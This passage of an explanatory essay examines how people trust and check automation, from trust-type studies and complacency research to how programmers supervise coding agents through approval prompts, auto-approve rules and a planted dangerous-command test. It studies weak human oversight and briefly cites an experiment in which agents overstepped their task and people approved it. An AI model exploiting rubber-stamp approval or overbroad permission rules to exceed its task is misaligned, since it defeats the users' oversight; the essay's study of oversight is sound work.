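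Users also decide which situations the system handles. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers …*, cite findings that drivers take back control because they expect the automation to fail. Two drivers of identical cars can therefore see very different success rates. Suppose the car handles 95 per cent of easy situations and 50 per cent of hard ones, and that a third of situations are hard. A driver who never takes over will see it succeed 80 per cent of the time, while one who takes over before every hard situation will see it succeed 95 per cent of the time.

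The cautious driver's figure is accurate for the situations where that driver uses the car. It becomes dangerous if the driver forgets why it is so high and starts leaving hard situations to the car too. A passenger who has only watched the cautious driver may make the same mistake sooner.

Laboratory experiments usually give everyone the same tasks and feedback, so they rarely show how much differences in feedback affect users' conclusions. Drivers in month-long field studies differ in how they use automation, as do new and experienced users of AI agents. But drivers also choose different roads, and agent users choose different jobs for their agents, so their different conclusions may come as much from what they saw as from how they interpreted it.

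### Bayesians, oscillators and disbelievers

Several researchers have tried to group people by how their trust changes. Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones while using a joystick to keep a marker on target. The drones reported possible threats and were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang then fitted a version of the Bayesian rule to each person, with separate weights for successes and failures.

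They then grouped the participants into three types by their average trust and how far their ratings strayed from the fitted rule. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that followed the rule. "Oscillators" had trust that swung unpredictably. "Disbelievers" had trust that stayed low.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people. In the task, a soldier searched 100 houses, and a drone advised whether to send an armoured robot in first, which was safer but slower. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two types and were less extroverted than the oscillators.

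In the largest of these studies, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) tested whether personality could predict someone's type before they used the system. They gave 130 people a questionnaire covering 28 characteristics, then 100 trials with an automated threat detector that was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. They classed 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators.

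Everyone learned after each trial whether the detector had been right, even if they hadn't checked the images. So the disbelievers' low trust can't have come from seeing fewer of its successes. The fitted values suggest that they interpreted the same feedback differently. On average, disbelievers gave a failure about fifteen times the weight of a success, while Bayesian decision makers gave successes slightly more weight than failures.

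The average fitted values suggest that disbelievers also started much lower, at about 0.18 compared with 0.64. Those values imply that starting beliefs still carried about 60 per cent of the weight in both groups after 100 trials. The experiment was therefore too short to distinguish people who weigh failures heavily from people who arrive with a firm low opinion, as the comparison between Emma and a very stubborn David would suggest.

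Disbelievers followed the Bayesian rule nearly as closely as the group labelled "Bayesian", and their distrust could be reasonable. In the condition where the detector was right 62 per cent of the time, only 8 of its 44 danger alerts were real, but 54 of its 56 all-clear signals were correct. Participants therefore had good reason to distrust the detector if they thought mainly about the alerts, or to trust it if they thought mainly about the all-clears. The fitted rule treats false alarms and missed dangers alike, so it doesn't separate participants who focused on different signals from those who simply weighed failures differently.

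Distrust led disbelievers to check the images more often, on 78 per cent of trials compared with 51 per cent for Bayesian decision makers. They spotted threats about as well but did worse on the joystick task (562 points out of 1,000, compared with 695), probably because checking took time away from it.

### Predicting a user's type

Chung and Yang found significant differences between the types on seven of the 28 characteristics. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. Oscillators tended to be more extroverted, cheerful and intellectually curious, and to believe more strongly in separate roles for men and women. The types also differed on the high-expectations part of the perfect automation questionnaire.

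With 28 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance alone. Seven did, but none would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons, which would require a p-value below about 0.002. The smallest was 0.008. Low expectations among disbelievers and the gap in extroversion between disbelievers and oscillators deserve more confidence, because Bhat and colleagues also found both. The difference in neuroticism was not significant in their study, though it fits the link between emotional stability and trust among Chinese drivers. All-or-none thinking did not distinguish the types in Chung and Yang's study. This counts against the idea that such thinking makes trust collapse after errors, because oscillators should then have shown more of it.

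The researchers used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted type. The tree was right 70 per cent of the time. Classifying everyone as a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants were of that type.

The tree was better than that guess at finding the exceptions, identifying 88 per cent of disbelievers and all the oscillators. But in a group with the same mix as the full sample, it would misclassify about four in ten Bayesian decision makers, so around half the people it flagged as exceptions would be Bayesian decision makers. A trainer who used it to pick drivers for extra coaching would waste much of the effort.

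Even these figures may overstate the tree's performance. Chung and Yang describe testing it on a fifth of the participants, or 26 people, who would include only a handful of oscillators. But a score of exactly 70.0 per cent is impossible with 26 people, whereas 91 out of 130 gives that score, so it may include people whose data helped to build the tree.

### How teams come to disagree

People who work together also learn about a system from each other. *TIP* (2023) models trust in teams of several people and several robots by combining a person's own experience of a robot with what they learn about it from teammates. This model predicted people's trust more accurately than one that used only their own experience.

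Sharing experience can bring opinions within a team together while magnifying small differences between teams. Suppose two crews use the same system, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In one crew, the first attempt works, the user recommends the system and everyone tries it. In the other, the first attempt fails, the user warns the others and nobody uses it again. The crews end up with different opinions of the system because of luck on a single attempt.

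Users can also miscount failures when other people retell them. If Carol sees eight successes and two failures, then hears colleagues describe the same two failures and takes them for new ones, her trust will be 0.64 instead of 0.75. Her trust will then equal Frank's, even though she has no bias of her own.

Renata and Lee simulated team members who take turns using automation and talk to one another about it (*Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, 2026). The members' trust levels didn't converge over time, which Renata and Lee say is consistent with data from human participants. Small disturbances could move trust towards different end points. They argue that researchers have assumed convergence because most studies last only hours or days, and that trust levels within a crew on a long space mission would have much more time to diverge.

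A simulation can show that this is possible but not how often real teams do it. There has also been little theory to test. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) pointed out that a model of how trust develops between a person and an automated system covered neither groups of three or more nor the spread of distrust through reputation.

### Whether the trust types are real

The three types may reflect the method more than real differences between people. All three studies used k-means clustering, which divides people into however many groups the researcher asks for, even if there are no natural gaps between them. The researchers chose three partly by looking for the point where adding another group no longer improved the fit much. This is a common rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that people fall into distinct groups.

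Guo and Yang also chose their two measures after looking at the trust curves. They noticed that some people strayed from the predictions and that four almost always reported very low trust, so they picked measures that would separate these groups. Two later studies, one by Bhat and colleagues and one by Chung and Yang, used the same measures, and Yang took part in all three studies. Finding the same three types again is weaker confirmation than it appears, because almost any large group will include some people with low trust and some with erratic ratings.

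Studies that used other methods found other types of users. Chung and Yang describe one study that included how often people took a robot's advice and found two groups, "followers" and "preservers". Another used twelve measures to sort drivers into "confident" and "skeptical" groups. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) groups people by parameters fitted to their responses to events, so two people with very different average trust could be in the same group if their trust changed in similar ways.

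Oscillators are the most doubtful type. By definition, the fitted rule predicts them badly, which can happen for many reasons. Someone who moves the rating slider carelessly, or gets bored halfway through 100 trials, would look much like someone whose trust really swings.

All three studies were also limited to simulated drones and sessions of about an hour, mostly with people in their early twenties. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, said that how the field in which people use a technology affects their trust in it was an open question. A person who disbelieves a threat detector that is wrong a third of the time might trust a car or an AI agent. None of the three studies tested the same people on a second system or on another day, which would be the simplest way to find out whether their disbelief persists.

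## Complacency: when checking less is a mistake and when it is reasonable

Checking a system takes time and attention, as it did for the disbelievers in Chung and Yang's experiment, so checking less may be reasonable.

Complacency is checking a system too little, given how often it fails and how much harm a failure would cause. The amount of checking alone doesn't show whether someone is complacent. A pilot who looks at a fuel gauge every ten minutes may be checking it too rarely or more often than necessary, depending on how often the gauge goes wrong and what happens if it does.

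### Complacency, automation bias and loss of vigilance

Trust is an attitude, while complacency is a behavior, so a programmer who trusts an AI agent but reads all the code it writes isn't complacent.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. In a simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who received a false engine warning shut the engine down, though they said in interviews that they would only reduce such an engine's power to idle. Researchers call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the automation gave no warning an error of omission. Some researchers count both as automation bias, but here the term covers only errors of commission. Complacency often leads to automation bias, since a user who doesn't check advice can't tell that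 it is wrong. But a doctor might examine a scan carefully and still be swayed by a program that has marked a harmless spot as a tumour.

Complacency is different from loss of vigilance, which is the decline in attention during a long, monotonous watch. Someone who has lost vigilance can stare at a display and fail to notice a change, while a complacent person may be wide awake but looking at something else. A rest break might help with loss of vigilance but probably not with complacency.

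### The 1993 experiment

The best-known evidence of complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions.

In the main experiment, participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a target, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a set of engine gauges. An automatic routine monitored the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant had to notice it and respond.

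Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The routine always caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) for some participants and nine (56.25 per cent) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with about 82 per cent for participants whose automation alternated in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

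Perhaps the changes in reliability kept people checking because they were unsure what to expect. Average reliability can't explain the gap, because the alternating routine caught 72 per cent of malfunctions overall, between the rates of the two constant routines. A lack of evidence can't explain it either, since the less reliable constant routine missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, giving its users plenty of chances to learn that it needed watching.

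In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This counts against loss of vigilance as the cause, since only watching gauges is more monotonous than doing other tasks as well. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency, which appeared only when other tasks competed for attention.

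The automation was far less reliable than an autopilot or a modern car, as even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight. Missing a failure also affected only the participants' scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a cockpit.

Later results show that people don't always pay less attention to the automation that seems most reliable. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays at once, which were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally between the displays, and they detected failures about equally well on each. They did worse when their workload was higher, which fits the 1993 results. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false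 alarms, presumably because an alarm attracts attention.

Participants who divided their attention equally between the displays probably used it poorly. The worst display failed six times as often as the best, so if failures on each did equal harm, it needed checking more often. These participants may have watched one display too little and another too much, which an average across displays would not show.

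### How uneventful use leads to less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the research on complacency and automation bias in a single model centred on attention. In the model, a person's attitudes and past experience affect how readily they become complacent. The system's reliability and the person's workload then affect how much attention they move from the automation to other work. They may look at raw data less often, or look without taking it in. If the automation fails then, they may miss the failure or follow wrong advice.

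When a person skips a check, usually nothing goes wrong. They have saved effort without visible harm, which makes them readier to skip the next one. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. A failure with noticeable consequences has the opposite effect, but good automation rarely fails, so people have far more experiences that encourage them to check less.

Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of the failures of the hypothetical aid that fails once in 200 uses. A user checks all of the first 100 uses, then halves the share they check after every 100 uses in which they notice no failure. They therefore check 50 of the second 100 and 25 of the third. The chance of catching at least one failure is 33 per cent in the first 100 uses, 18 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. If users can notice failures only by checking, about half of them will reach 300 uses without noticing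 one, and will then check only one use in eight. On average, the aid fails one and a half times in 300 uses.

This cycle does not require the user to be lazy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units that learn, which reproduced the basic complacency effect and the benefit of variable reliability. It also reproduced the finding that people monitor automation better if it returns control to them from time to time. The simulation has no motives, so learning alone can produce this pattern, although the pattern might have a different cause in human operators.

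An aid that highlights where to look can also misdirect people's attention. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants looked for aircraft on conflicting paths. One form of automation highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, and another did more of the decision-making. When the highlighting failed too, participants were worse at noticing that the more advanced automation had failed. They had apparently used the highlighting to decide which aircraft to check. Two layers of automation therefore protect users less than they seem to if users rely on one to check the other.

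Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. That makes sense if uneventful use causes complacency, because most practice is uneventful.

### How often an ideal monitor would look

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that experiments like the one from 1993 measure the wrong thing. A person with several tasks can't look at everything all the time, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. In their view, a missed failure shows complacency only if the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

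Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and then disappears. Someone who glances at the gauge every 30 seconds will catch a third of such faults, which is about what people using automation with constant reliability achieved in the 1993 study. To catch 82 per cent, they would have to glance about every 12 seconds. Whether the extra glances are worthwhile depends on how much they interfere with the other tasks and how much harm a missed fault does.

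Calling operators complacent can wrongly blame them for poor design. *Complacency*, a blog post by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." If a gauge shows a fault too briefly for a busy person to catch it, the designer should change the gauge.

Researchers have since tried to work out how often an ideal operator would check an automated system. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. A comparison of the model with earlier data found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency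 should have made them less efficient.

According to that model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. By another standard, the value of a look depends on the chance of finding a failure, so people should check a less reliable system more often. A person could therefore be complacent by one standard but not by another, so researchers need to state which standard they are using and why.

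Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer to a direct test in 2008 by measuring checking itself instead of inferring it from a missed failure. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers knew which readings a person had to look up to confirm it. Participants often skipped some of these readings, and those who skipped the most were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Moray and Inagaki could still reply that confirming every diagnosis in full may not have been worth the time.

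### Whether complacency explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raised a more sweeping objection in *Human factors and folk models*. They argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. In their view, the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into things researchers can measure, no evidence could show it to be wrong, and people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

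After an accident, an investigator may say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the warning, the explanation is circular. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, makes the same complaint about "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is happening around them. In hindsight, anyone can find something the crew didn't know and call it a loss of awareness. Dekker says investigators combined complacency and loss of situation awareness in this circular way after a 2006 crash at Lexington, Kentucky, in which a crew took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died. He also describes a prosecution that used an operator's supposed loss of situation awareness as evidence of criminal negligence.

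Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that many experiments support the concepts used in human factors research. They argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust can be measured through behaviour, bodily signals or people's own reports, and that each is distinct from how well someone performs. Evidence can therefore show claims about them to be false.

Their reply answers the charge that such ideas are untestable in principle. It is a weaker defense of complacency, which isn't one of the three concepts they set out to defend and which researchers have often inferred from poor performance. But the reply also applies to complacency if researchers measure checking separately from performance and say beforehand how much checking is enough. The claim that a group is complacent can then be shown to be wrong, as the sampling model suggests it sometimes is.

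The charge of circularity still applies to many accident reports. Knowing that an operator checked too little doesn't explain why, and the reason matters for preventing the next accident. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 near Doncaster, in England, in which railway workers walked back along an open line after lunch without having trains stopped. The workers later agreed that complacency was a factor. They had walked along the line without incident earlier that day and assumed they could do so again. That assumption explains what they did, and calling it complacency adds little.

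Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance summarises, proposes asking whether people didn't notice a risk or noticed it and accepted it. For automation, this means asking how often users believed the system failed and how much a failure mattered to them.

### When a check pays

Both questions fit into a simple rule. A check is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

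failure probability × chance that a check catches the failure × loss from an uncaught failure > cost of the check

For the aid that fails once in 200 uses, suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80 per cent of failures, and that an uncaught failure takes 300 minutes to repair. Each check then saves 1/200 × 0.8 × 300, or 1.2 minutes, of repair work on average. This is more than the minute the check takes, so checking is worthwhile.

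Now suppose the user believes that the aid fails only once in 1,000 uses. By the same calculation, a check seems to be worth 0.24 minutes, so the user stops checking. This decision is sound given the belief, but the belief is wrong. The user now checks less than they should at the real failure rate, which is complacency as defined here. They need to know the true failure rate. Telling them to be more careful wouldn't correct the mistake, because they already weigh the time a check takes against the time it seems to save.

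Other users may stop for quite different reasons, as these examples show. In each case the check takes one minute.

| User | Failure rate used | Chance of catching a failure | Loss that counts for the user (minutes) | Value of a check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the failure rate | 1 in 200 | 0.8 | 300 | 1.2 |
| Believes failures are rarer | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 300 | 0.24 |
| Knows the rate but bears a fifth of the loss | 1 in 200 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.24 |
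| Knows the rate but is tired | 1 in 200 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.75 |

The user who bears a fifth of the loss has no false belief. For example, a programmer may know exactly how often an agent's code fails but leave colleagues to do most of the repairs. An observer who only counts checks can't tell this programmer from one with a false belief, because both behave identically. Better information would change the behaviour of the programmer with the false belief, but the other would need a reason to care about the colleagues' time.

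The tired user is right that a one-minute check isn't worth making in that state. Taking a break or making a quicker check might be better. A six-second glance takes 0.1 minutes and saves an average of 0.3, so it is worth making even though it catches only a fifth of failures.

Checking is most useful when the user knows where failures occur. If all the failures fall in the one use in ten that is difficult, checking a difficult use saves 12 minutes on average and checking an easy one saves nothing. Over 200 uses, checking everything takes 200 minutes and saves 240 on average. Checking only the 20 difficult uses takes 20 minutes and saves the same 240. An observer might call a user who checks only the difficult uses complacent for skipping nine checks in ten, although that user does better than someone who checks everything.

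The one-minute check saves time on average only if the aid fails more often than once in 240 uses, which is close to the true rate of once in 200. Small errors in a user's estimate can therefore change the decision, but a user who wrongly stops checking loses an average of only 0.2 minutes per use. If an uncaught failure wasted 30,000 minutes instead of 300, each check would prevent an average loss of two hours, and even someone who believed that the aid failed once in 1,000 uses would keep checking. A false belief does the most damage when it is far from the truth and the possible loss is large, as when a driver believes that a car will always stop for an obstacle.

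The rule leaves out the evidence that each check gives about the failure rate, so occasional checks are worth more than the calculation suggests, especially for a new or recently updated system.

### Better automation and less effort

As a system improves, each check is less likely to catch an error, so users have good reason to check less often. But checking less can make their work worse, as Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter used the CVs in 44 job applications to judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Some had no AI help, while others received recommendations from a higher- or lower-quality AI.

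Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than recruiters with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the AI's recommendation automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved during the experiment. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects, presumably because they had more knowledge of their own to add.

The lower accuracy of the recruiters with the better AI doesn't prove that they were complacent. Suppose an update improves the hypothetical aid from one failure in 200 uses to one in 250. A one-minute check now saves an average of only 0.96 minutes of repairs, so a well-informed user stops checking. Before the update, checking caught 80 per cent of failures, and one use in 1,000 ended in an uncaught failure. Afterwards, one use in 250 does, four times as many. But the average time spent on checks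 and repairs together falls from 1.3 minutes per use to 1.2.

The balance of harm and benefit is different for people who suffer from the failures without sharing in the time saved. An applicant who is wrongly rejected, for example, gains nothing from the time the recruiter saves. An employer who buys a better AI expecting better decisions may also be disappointed, even if every recruiter has responded sensibly to their own workload.

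The experiment shows that a system's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how accurate people will be when they use it. It doesn't show that worse AI generally makes people more accurate, because guessing mathematical ability from a CV is a narrow task and the result depends on people having something useful to add to the AI's recommendation. Where the system is much better than its user, the user's close attention may add little or even make the outcome worse. Similar questions arise when programmers approve an AI agent's actions out of habit.

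### Losing the ability to check

Checking less can also make later checks less effective, because people's skills can decay. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, lists skill decay among the long-term effects of automation. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about plant operators.

Skill loss lowers the chance that a check catches a failure. If that chance falls from 80 to 60 per cent for the aid that fails once in 200 uses, the checking rule values a one-minute check at 0.9 minutes, less than the time it takes. A user who stopped checking because of a false belief could then have a good reason not to start again, even after learning the true failure rate.

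The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to point out possible growths in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

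Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points had a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Loss of skill is one possible cause, but the researchers couldn't isolate it because they didn't assign doctors at random to work with or without AI. Anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have had less time for each patient. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture.

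Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is less than they had found without AI before its introduction. If loss of unaided skill were the only cause, the AI should have made up for at least some of it, and in randomised trials such tools have usually raised detection rates above those of unaided doctors. This suggests that something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, reduced detection in the later period whether or not the AI was on.

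Even if the AI caused the whole drop, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but changed where they looked, after getting used to a system that marked suspicious spots. The participants who relied on highlighted aircraft in the 2025 air traffic experiment seem to have done something similar. The doctors' old viewing habits might return within days of working without the AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to record where the doctors looked and follow them for longer after the AI was switched off.

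## How people's supervision of AI agents changes with experience

A programmer supervising an AI agent has more choice about how to check it than the doctors in the colonoscopy study. Usage records and surveys published in 2026 suggest that as people gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. This could mean that they supervise it better or that they have stopped looking closely.

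### How a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it originally asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default on its individual and team plans, so the figures below mostly describe people who started out with approval prompts.

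Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. Before running the test, the agent shows the command in a permission prompt. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. A programmer who is tired of prompts can write a standing rule, such as one that allows any Python command, or turn on auto-approve. The programmer can still stop or redirect the agent while it works. For a bigger job, the agent can first present a plan for the programmer to accept or reject.

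An approval prompt shows the command an agent wants to run, but the command may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 user reports about agents and files, of which 80 involved auto-approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. These counts can't show how often auto-approval goes well, because people seldom write a report when nothing has gone wrong.

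Plans are easier to read than commands, but they leave things out too. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing agents' plans, points out that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses about the code.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude Code's records to compare users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

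Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Users who answer every approval prompt can refuse a bad action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to step in when the agent goes wrong, so a rising interruption rate suggests that they are still watching.

The same two trends would appear if experienced users had stopped reading commands and stepped in only when the agent was obviously stuck. Users' reasons for interrupting fit either explanation. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17 per cent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much; and in 7 per cent, users had received enough help to continue on their own.

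The interruption rate could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they answer approval prompts and 21 per cent when they use auto-approve, however experienced they are. If auto-approval grows from 20 to 40 per cent of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Longer turns would also raise the rate. If a user has a 0.5 per cent chance of interrupting at each action, they will interrupt about 5 per cent of turns with ten actions and about 9 per cent of those with nineteen.

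Anthropic acknowledges two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may approve each action because that was the default setting. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have liked auto-approve from the start. The auto-approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day.

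### How to tell better supervision from less scrutiny

How well people supervise an agent depends on which turns they interrupt, not just how many. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 turns. A user who interrupts 50 turns and stops 15 of the mistakes supervises much better than one who interrupts 90 turns and stops 5.

The two accounts make different predictions about data that researchers could collect.

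| What to measure | If experienced users supervise better | If experienced users look less closely |
|---|---|---|
| Which turns they interrupt | Mostly turns with a serious mistake | Mostly turns where the agent is slow or visibly stuck |
| Planted mistakes that show no symptoms | They catch at least as many as new users do | They catch fewer |
| Where they use auto-approve | Mostly where mistakes are easy to undo | Everywhere |
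| Harm per 1,000 actions on similar tasks | No higher than for new users | Higher |

Ideally, researchers would follow the same people from their first session, and report interruptions per action separately for users with and without prompts.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. The study recorded where people looked, what they did and how confident they were. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Watching the agent therefore isn't enough if the user doesn't know what a mistake would look like. Repeating the experiment with new and experienced users would test whether practice helps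 people find hidden defects.

Some of Anthropic's data support the more optimistic account. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the agent was improving over the same months, so the staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct. Anthropic also found that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public programming interface appeared to be irreversible, so most mistakes can be corrected afterwards. At that rate, however, someone who let 1,000 actions through unread would let through about eight irreversible ones.

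### Approving almost everything

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans.

People could read every prompt carefully and still approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 1,000 were for a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.9 per cent. Plans differ from prompts because people reject a plan when they would prefer another approach, but few have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Rejection rates for plans also vary between tools, and *Waypoint* cites another system, HULA, whose users approved 82 per cent of plans. Still, the contrast between plans and prompts shows that Claude Code's users are willing to say no, so general passivity is unlikely to explain the 97 per cent.

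That figure also leaves out everyone who no longer sees prompts. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. It also reports that 62 per cent of users have at some time either switched off all prompts or stopped one kind by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command, which is a text instruction to the computer.

Standing rules can be broader than they look. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. About 5 per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, so in practice such a rule allows nearly everything. A programmer who thinks the rule only permits running tests is mistaken about what they have approved.

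### The planted command

The approval rate doesn't measure whether people would notice a dangerous request, so Anthropic ran a test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a workspace built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

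Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Users in ordinary work refuse 3 per cent of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, those who had already seen 50 prompts were barely distinguishing the dangerous command from harmless ones.

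With so many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that the result applies to ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and by the checking rule described earlier, someone who expects no loss from a bad command gains nothing by reading it. It is debatable whether that is complacency. Some testers may also have read the command without recognising the danger, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than attention. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the result could be biased in either direction.

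The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is harder to interpret than the average. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and the post doesn't say how Anthropic chose when to show it. If careful testers read slowly and never reached 50 prompts, while hasty ones clicked through 80, only the hasty ones could have seen the command late in a session. The detection rate would then fall even if no tester became less attentive. Testers in long sessions may also have been doing different tasks or been more tired.

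About 83 per cent of testers approved the command early in a session, so repetition would explain the smaller part of the problem even if it caused the whole decline. The decline also happened within a single session, so it can't show how a programmer's attention changes over months, when the programmer has time to learn which commands need closer checking.

Anthropic published these results to justify changing its product, and it benefits if customers let its agent work longer without stopping. In its February study, the company had also argued against rules requiring people to approve every action. It therefore had reason to look for evidence that approval works badly, and it chose the tests. But it published the raw count and described the conditions, and an independent result is consistent with its findings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment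 by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

### What programmers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

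They described becoming more careless about some requests than others. About 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. Some interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. If people really behave this way, they are checking the difficult uses and accepting the rest, as a sensible user of the hypothetical aid would. The planted command gives reason to doubt that they do, because it was the kind of request these people say they examine.

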